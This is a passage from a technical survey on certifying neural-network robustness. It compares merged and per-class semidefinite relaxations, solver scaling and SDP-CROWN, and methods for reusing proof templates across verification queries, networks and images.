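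Adding the inequality s₃(a₁ − x) ≥ 0, obtained by multiplying s₃ ≥ 0 by a₁ − x ≥ 0, fixes the example by raising the merged bound to 0.8. It requires the ReLU constraint a₁ ≥ x to hold on average in the cases that select class 3. In a hundred-class problem, adding one such inequality for each pair of switch and unit in a layer of 100 units would take 9,900 inequalities.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses inequalities of this type for one output condition at a time. It describes each ReLU by its output a and by a − x, its output minus its input. Both are always at least zero, so the product of any two such quantities is too, and the program can require every matrix entry to be at least zero. In the paper's tests on 100 networks, the resulting bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. If we added the switches to the matrix, the same requirement would include s₃(a₁ −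 x) ≥ 0.

### Removing stable neurons

Boyer and colleagues also shrink the matrices by removing units that are always on. Such a unit's output is a linear function of the previous layer, so the verifier can substitute that function wherever the unit appears.

After this substitution, a ReLU's equation can contain products of units from distant layers, and no block in the layered form has entries for these products. The verifier replaces each product with linear bounds based on the ranges of the two units. Including every combination of bounds would give an exponential number of constraints, so Boyer and colleagues keep only four per ReLU.

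Suppose two neighbouring layers of 100 units each have 60 units that are always on and 40 that are unstable. Removing the always-on units reduces the block from 201 rows to 81, and from 40,401 entries to 6,561. But the ReLU equations are now inequalities, so the bound can become looser.

For the merged program, removing these units cut the running time by more than 60% when stable active units outnumbered unstable ones by at least 1.5 to 1. The bound also loosened less when more units were stable. On the 9×100 network, however, removing the units lowered the merged program's certification rate more than that of the per-class programs. The merged program's result comes from only ten images because the program was so slow with the units left in.

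### Certified images and running times

The main experiment compares the merged program with two per-class methods, the layered SDP alone and the layered SDP with 10% of the RLT cuts. The merged program used all the RLT cuts on 9×100 and CIFAR-100, and 60% of them on 9×200. Each entry gives the number of certified images out of those the network classified correctly, and the mean time to check an image against all rival classes.

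| Network | Merged SDP | Per-class, layered | Per-class, layered with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100, MNIST | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 559 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s |
| 9×200, MNIST | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 906 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | 72,136 s | 92,776 s |

On 9×100, the merged program certified 16 fewer images than the layered SDP and took more than ten times as long. Using all the cuts didn't make up for the looser treatment of the switches and the stable units.

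On 9×200, the merged program certified 15 more images than either per-class method. The tightness argument rules out merging itself as the cause. The cause is probably the larger share of cuts, as Boyer and colleagues suggest, but the experiment merged the rivals, changed the share of cuts and changed the removal of stable units all at once. Using 10% of cuts in the per-class method also certified no additional images on either MNIST network, whereas Lan and colleagues doubled their count on 9×100 with up to 20%. Boyer and colleagues retrained the networks, so their counts aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

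On 9×200, the merged program was faster than the per-class method with cuts, but more than five times slower than the plain layered method. *Cascading Robustness Verification* runs quick verifiers before slow ones, and the same approach could combine the layered and merged programs. Running the layered SDP first and the merged program only on the 44 images left uncertified would certify at least 71 images. It would average about 906 + 0.44 × 5,054 = 3,130 seconds per image, if the merged program takes its average time on those 44.

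The CIFAR-100 result is strong evidence about speed but not about tightness. Boyer and colleagues timed each per-class method on a single image, so there are no certified counts to compare. The task was also easy for a verifier. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and ε was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### How the time grows with the number of classes

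Boyer and colleagues describe the layered method's running time as growing exponentially with the number of classes. But a loop over K − 1 programs of a fixed size grows only linearly. Dividing the reported times by the number of rivals gives a rough cost for one program:

| Network | Rivals | One layered per-class program | Merged program | Merged ÷ per-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 9 | 62 s | 5,896 s | 95 |
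| 9×200 | 9 | 101 s | 5,054 s | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 729 s | 2,091 s | 2.9 |

The layered method took 80 times as long in total on CIFAR-100 as on 9×200. There were 11 times as many rivals, and each program took about 7 times as long. The networks and their inputs also differ, so the slowdown per program is weak evidence about the effect of extra classes.

The last column shows the minimum number of rivals at which merging saves time. With the cuts used here, merging would have needed at least 95 rivals to save time on 9×100 but only three on CIFAR-100.

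In a second experiment, Boyer and colleagues varied the number of classes more directly. They combined three datasets of handwritten characters and clothing, then trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of the classes. They used one image per class and ε = 0.01. As the number of classes grew, the time for the per-class method with cuts rose steeply, while the time for the merged program stayed about the same.

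However, the merged program grows with K. Each rival adds a row to the last block, and the number of inequalities for pairs of rivals grows with the square of K. With 99 rivals there are about 9,700 ordered pairs, and with 999 there are almost a million. As in the mixed-integer program, the verifier can drop rivals that the logit ranges rule out, which may remove most of these pairs at small radii, but a per-class verifier can skip the same rivals.

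### Solving larger programs

Both formulations scale poorly with general-purpose solvers. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues state that the usual interior-point methods need time on the order of n⁶ and memory on the order of n⁴ for n neurons. Doubling the number of neurons would multiply the time by 64 and the memory by 16.

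Their own solver searches for multipliers, as DeepSDP does, but improves them in small steps. Any allowed set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop as soon as the bound certifies the input. Each step needs the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The solver estimates it with forward and backward passes through the network, without storing the matrix, so memory use grows only in proportion to n.

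This made SDPs practical for convolutional networks. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 1% with linear programming to 88%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%. But Batten and colleagues found the method very sensitive to its settings, and it certified no images on their four deep networks.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by writing the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. A matrix with 1,000 rows then has 2,000 unknowns instead of about 500,000. The new problem isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a suboptimal solution, whose value is not a safe bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for multipliers that prove the solution optimal.

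Depth causes a different difficulty. Interior-point solvers work reliably only if some allowed matrix has only strictly positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that such matrices tend to disappear as layers are added. They tested networks with 20 units per layer on 5-by-5-pixel images, using very high numerical precision. The solver finished at least 94% of the problems with up to eight layers, 18% to 26% with ten layers and none with 16.

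Ueda and colleagues propose five changes to the program, which together solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. They also report that the usual range constraints on hidden units bring no benefit and make the numerical problem worse. This conflicts with Raghunathan and colleagues' earlier finding that, without such constraints on the intermediate layers, their SDP left more than 90% of images uncertified. Ueda and colleagues used much smaller networks, and their programs may depend less on these ranges.

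The merged program has this numerical problem at any depth. Its constraints set the average of each s_j² equal to the average of s_j, and the average of each product of two different switches to zero. With class 1 as the correct class, the average of (s₂ + … + s_K − 1)² is therefore 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so every allowed matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Replacing one switch with 1 minus the sum of the others removes this particular cause.

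### Keeping the rivals separate on larger networks

*SDP-CROWN* takes a different approach to limiting the computation that SDPs require. It keeps the per-class formulation and the backward pass of linear-bound methods, and uses a small SDP only to improve the constant in each linear bound. The improvement applies when the input set is a Euclidean ball.

In the earlier example of −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) on the unit disc, ordinary linear-bound methods use the linear lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1, which holds on the whole surrounding box. SDP-CROWN keeps both slopes but raises the constant to −0.71, because the bound only needs to hold on the disc. This raises the lower bound on the function's minimum over the disc from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum.

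For each layer, the SDP reduces to a formula with one adjustable number. The verifier tunes this number together with the slopes, so it never has to store a matrix of products. This allowed it to handle a network with 65,000 neurons, while full SDP methods become impractical above about 10,000.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for 200 images and the mean time per image. The Lipschitz method multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, and its time is the total for computing those constants.

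| Method | Small MNIST network | Large MNIST network | Large CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 54 | 84 | 72.5 |
| Full SDP | 53 (0.3 h) | – | – |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 79.5 (88 s) | 63.5 (73 s) |
| β-CROWN, with splitting | 36 (302 s) | 0 (307 s) | 5 (289 s) |
| α-CROWN | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 0 (66 s) | 2.5 (47 s) |
| Lipschitz constants | 29 (0.02 s) | 77 (1 s) | 47.5 (1.2 s) |

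On the large networks, SDP-CROWN comes within nine percentage points of the upper bound from the attack. All the networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which is why the simple Lipschitz method also does well. On the only network where the full SDP was practical, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images and the full SDP certified 53%, so SDP-CROWN isn't always nearly as tight as an SDP.

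These results aren't directly comparable with those of Boyer and colleagues, who used the maximum norm. SDP-CROWN still needs a bound for each rival, but each extra rival adds a row to a backward pass instead of another SDP, so merging them would save much less. Its tests covered only ten-class problems.

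## Can a region certified once be reused for other inputs?

A verifier can certify a region of hidden-layer values once and reuse the result for later queries. If a new query's enclosure fits inside the region, the verifier skips the remaining layers and all K − 1 comparisons with rival classes. Reuse has made verification up to about three times faster when the queries are closely related changes to one image. On some networks, almost no enclosures fit, and the extra checks make verification slower.

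### Why a stored region is enough

Splitting the network after layer k gives f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the first k layers and h is the rest. A template is a set T of layer-k values for which the verifier has proved that h(t) lies in the correct-class region S for every t in T. For a new input set X, the verifier computes a set Q that contains g(X). If Q lies inside T, then f(x) lies in S for every x in X, and the verifier does not need to analyze h again.

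1. For every x in X, g(x) lies in Q and therefore in T.
2. So f(x) = h(g(x)) lies in S, and the query is certified.

If Q doesn't fit inside T, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual and loses only the time spent on the comparison. Reuse can even certify queries that would otherwise fail. The zonotope verifier DeepZ sometimes gives a looser bound for a smaller set, so it may fail on Q although it succeeded on T. A slower, tighter method is also practical for T, because the verifier runs it only once.

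The two-input network from earlier shows how different input sets can share a template. Its hidden outputs are a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and class 1 leads by 2a₂ − 2a₁ + 3. If both coordinates can move by up to 0.875 from (1, −1), a₁ lies between 0 and 1.75 and a₂ between 0.25 and 3.75. These bounds form a box in which the smallest margin is 0.5 − 3.5 + 3 = 0, so the box can serve as a template.

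If only x₁ moves, by up to 1.5, then a₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and a₂ between 0.5 and 3.5. Moving only x₂ by up to 1.5 gives the same two ranges, so both queries fit inside the template. Neither input set lies inside the ball that produced the template, and the two sets share only the point (1, −1), but the hidden layer sends both into the same box.

If x₁ can move by up to 2, a₂ can fall to 0 and the query no longer fits inside the certified region. The verifier then finishes the proof as usual with a zonotope, which gives a margin of at least 3.

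### Making and matching templates

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, credit the idea of sharing proofs between queries to Sprecher and colleagues (2021). The original method makes a template for one image as follows:

1. Search for the largest ε at which the verifier can certify the ball around the image.
2. Carry that ball to layer k and enclose the resulting zonotope in a box.
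3. The box contains extra points and may fail, so scale it to the largest size that the verifier can still certify through the remaining layers.

Both searches are approximate, because DeepZ can fail at one size and succeed at a larger one.

Matching a query against a box template is quick. The query matches if its range at every neuron lies within the stored range, which takes 400 comparisons for a layer of 200 neurons. The query can remain a zonotope, since the verifier needs only its range at each neuron. However, a single neuron outside its stored range prevents a match. A zonotope template could follow the safe region more closely, but testing whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, as described earlier.

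The original experiments dealt mainly with patch attacks, in which an attacker may change the pixels in any one 2-by-2 square of an MNIST image in any way. The square has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions, and the image is certified only if the proof succeeds for all of them. The main test used 100 images and a network with seven layers of 200 neurons.

One template per layer was enough. Templates after layers 2 and 3 matched 94.1% of the patches and reduced the time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Dividing the image into quarters and making a separate template for changes to each quarter raised the matching rate only to 95.0% and increased the time to 3.49 seconds, longer than without any templates.

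### The break-even condition

Measure time in units of one full proof. Let s be the share of a proof that comes after layer k, ρ the share of queries that match, q the time to check a query against the templates, b the time to build the templates, and r the number of queries. The average time per query is then

(1 − s) + q + b/r + (1 − ρ)s

This is less than 1 exactly when

ρs > q + b/r

The left side is the average work saved and the right side is the average overhead.

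For a template after layer 2, the 2021 timings imply that a match saves about 66% of a full proof (s), that checking for a match takes about 2.5% of one, and that building the template takes as long as about 20 proofs. Spread over 729 queries, the building time adds 2.8% to each, for a total overhead of about 5.4%. Reuse therefore saves time only if the matching rate exceeds 5.4/66, or about 8%. The actual rate was 85.6%, so reuse saved about 56% of the work before overhead. At that rate, the template would save more time than it took to build after about 40 queries.

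Repeating the calculation for other layers shows the trade-off:

| Template after layer | Patches matched | Work skipped per match | Break-even rate | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 78% | 6% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 66% | 8% | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 53% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 41% | 12% | 1.51 | 1.49 |

A match after layer 1 saves the most work, but few queries match there. The matching rate hardly rises after layer 3, so checking for a match at a later layer only reduces the work saved.

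The share of queries that templates can match is also limited, because a template can't contain a query that isn't safe. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture, DeepZ could certify only 42.2% of the patches, and templates after layers 2 and 3 matched 33.7%. The speed-up was 1.3x, compared with 1.9x on MNIST.

### When reuse failed to pay

The 2021 experiments covered a small number of networks and used template layers chosen by hand. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested the method much more widely. Its performance model simplifies the condition above by assuming that all L layers take the same time, so s = (L − k)/L, and that the overheads grow in proportion to the number of templates.

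One reason matching rates differ so much is that queries vary in how many unstable neurons they share. A template must be at least as wide as every query inside it, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those queries is also unstable in the template. Suppose 20 queries each have 10 unstable neurons in a layer of 200. If they are the same 10 every time, a template for all 20 queries needs only 10 unstable neurons. If no two queries share an unstable neuron, all 200 neurons in the template are unstable, and its bounds will probably be too loose to certify.

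Das and colleagues measure this with the share of "jointly stable" neurons, those stable in at least a chosen fraction of the queries. In the example, 95% of neurons are stable in all 20 queries in the favourable case, and none are in the other.

The experiments used six networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with seven layers of 200 neurons but trained in different ways. The queries changed 1 to 30 random pixels, a 2-by-2 patch or, on MNIST, the rotation, contrast and brightness together. Matching rates usually rose with joint stability and were higher in later layers. They were generally lower with standard or PGD training than with certified training.

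Joint stability is necessary but not sufficient for a good template. In the early layers of the standard and PGD networks for CIFAR-10, most neurons were jointly stable, yet few queries matched. Two queries can activate the same neurons and still have very different ranges.

The tool FastCert therefore tests reuse before relying on it. For each image, it builds one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and tries them on 200 sample queries. It keeps the layers where the matching rate exceeds the break-even rate. If no layer does, it verifies without templates.

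The main experiment was on attacks that change any three pixels. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check separately. The tools Calzone and CoVerD instead check larger sets, chosen so that every set of three lies inside at least one of them. Some queries allow more than 100 pixels to change. For each network, Das and colleagues tested ten images, using up to 75,000 queries per image.

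The table compares FastCert with the older policy of one template at layers 2 and 3, using DeepZ and queries from Calzone. A speed-up below 1 is a slowdown.

| Network | Queries certified | Matched, fixed policy | Matched, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed policy | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, patch training | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
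| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, large, patch training | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, multi-norm training | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Some matching rates exceed the share of queries certified, so they are presumably percentages of the certified queries alone.

The fixed policy slowed verification in 19 of the 48 combinations of network, query generator and enclosure type, by about 10% on average. FastCert reduced this slowdown to 1.6% in the cases where templates were useless, and it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average over all 48 combinations. The choice of layer matters. On the PGD network for MNIST, automatically choosing the layers and template counts raised the matching rate from almost nothing to 88.7%. The speed-up on that network was still only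 1.17, probably because most of the matches came late in the network.

Convolutional networks gained little, at most 8% with either policy. A convolution processes only a small part of the image at a time, so a local change affects different neurons depending on where it occurs. Queries about changes in different places become similar only in the later, fully connected layers, where little work is left to skip.

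### Which queries are similar enough

Reuse works best when hundreds or thousands of queries each change a small part of the same image, or all of it slightly. Changes to patches or to a few pixels qualify, but the results above show that the network must also respond to them in similar ways.

Templates can also be reused for geometric changes, because verifiers usually split the range of angles or brightness levels into small pieces. The 2021 experiments tested rotations of up to 2°, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%, splitting the ranges more and more finely. According to Das and colleagues, the coarsest division needed 64 queries per image and the finest 1,000. The matching rate rose from 73.1% to 94.9% and the speed-up from 1.6 to 2.9. Finer divisions also spread the time spent building the template over more queries, so the higher matching rate doesn't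 explain the whole gain in speed.

A wide range of rotations is harder to cover. When rotations of up to 40° in either direction were split into 200 pieces, one template matched 38.0% of the pieces. Three templates, built at different angles, matched 58.5% and gave a 1.4× speed-up.

A template made for one image does not help with the usual robustness query, which covers a single ball of radius ε around that image. Because there is only one query, building the template would take longer than proving the result directly.

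### Reuse across networks and images

Ugare and colleagues reuse templates when the network changes but the image stays the same. Developers often round a trained network's weights to fewer digits or remove some of them to make it run faster. The old proof may not hold for the new network, so the method has to check the templates again. It first runs the image through both networks and widens the template at some of the neurons whose values differ. It then checks each template once by passing it through the new network's remaining layers. The median speed-up over DeepZ was 1.55 times for rounded networks and 1.48 times for networks with weights removed, with a maximum of 4.1 times.

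Sharing a proof between different images is harder. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) found that even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A set containing the balls around both images would therefore be far larger than either ball. An alternative is to build templates in advance from thousands of training images, but the paper reports that this takes several hours and that existing versions work only with incomplete verifiers.

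The verifier BaVerLy checks images in small groups instead of storing templates. It propagates the ball around each image separately to a hidden layer, then joins the resulting sets for a few images of the same class that activate similar neurons. A mixed-integer program either certifies the whole group or identifies one image that may not be robust. If it identifies one, BaVerLy checks that image separately and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking images one by one, and it still reached a definite answer for each image.

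Complete verifiers can also reuse parts of a search. During branch and bound, a verifier may prove that no violation is possible with a particular combination of on and off units. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store these combinations and use a logic solver to skip them in later queries. Skipping them is sound if the new query's input set and its set of unsafe outputs both lie inside the earlier ones.

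Searching for the largest safe radius around an image produces suitable queries. If a verifier finds a violation at ε = 0.1 and then tries 0.05, every combination it ruled out at 0.1 remains ruled out. If it next tries 0.075, it can still reuse the combinations ruled out at 0.1, but not those ruled out only at 0.05, which may be possible in the larger region. On this task and two others, the method gave speed-ups of up to 1.9×.
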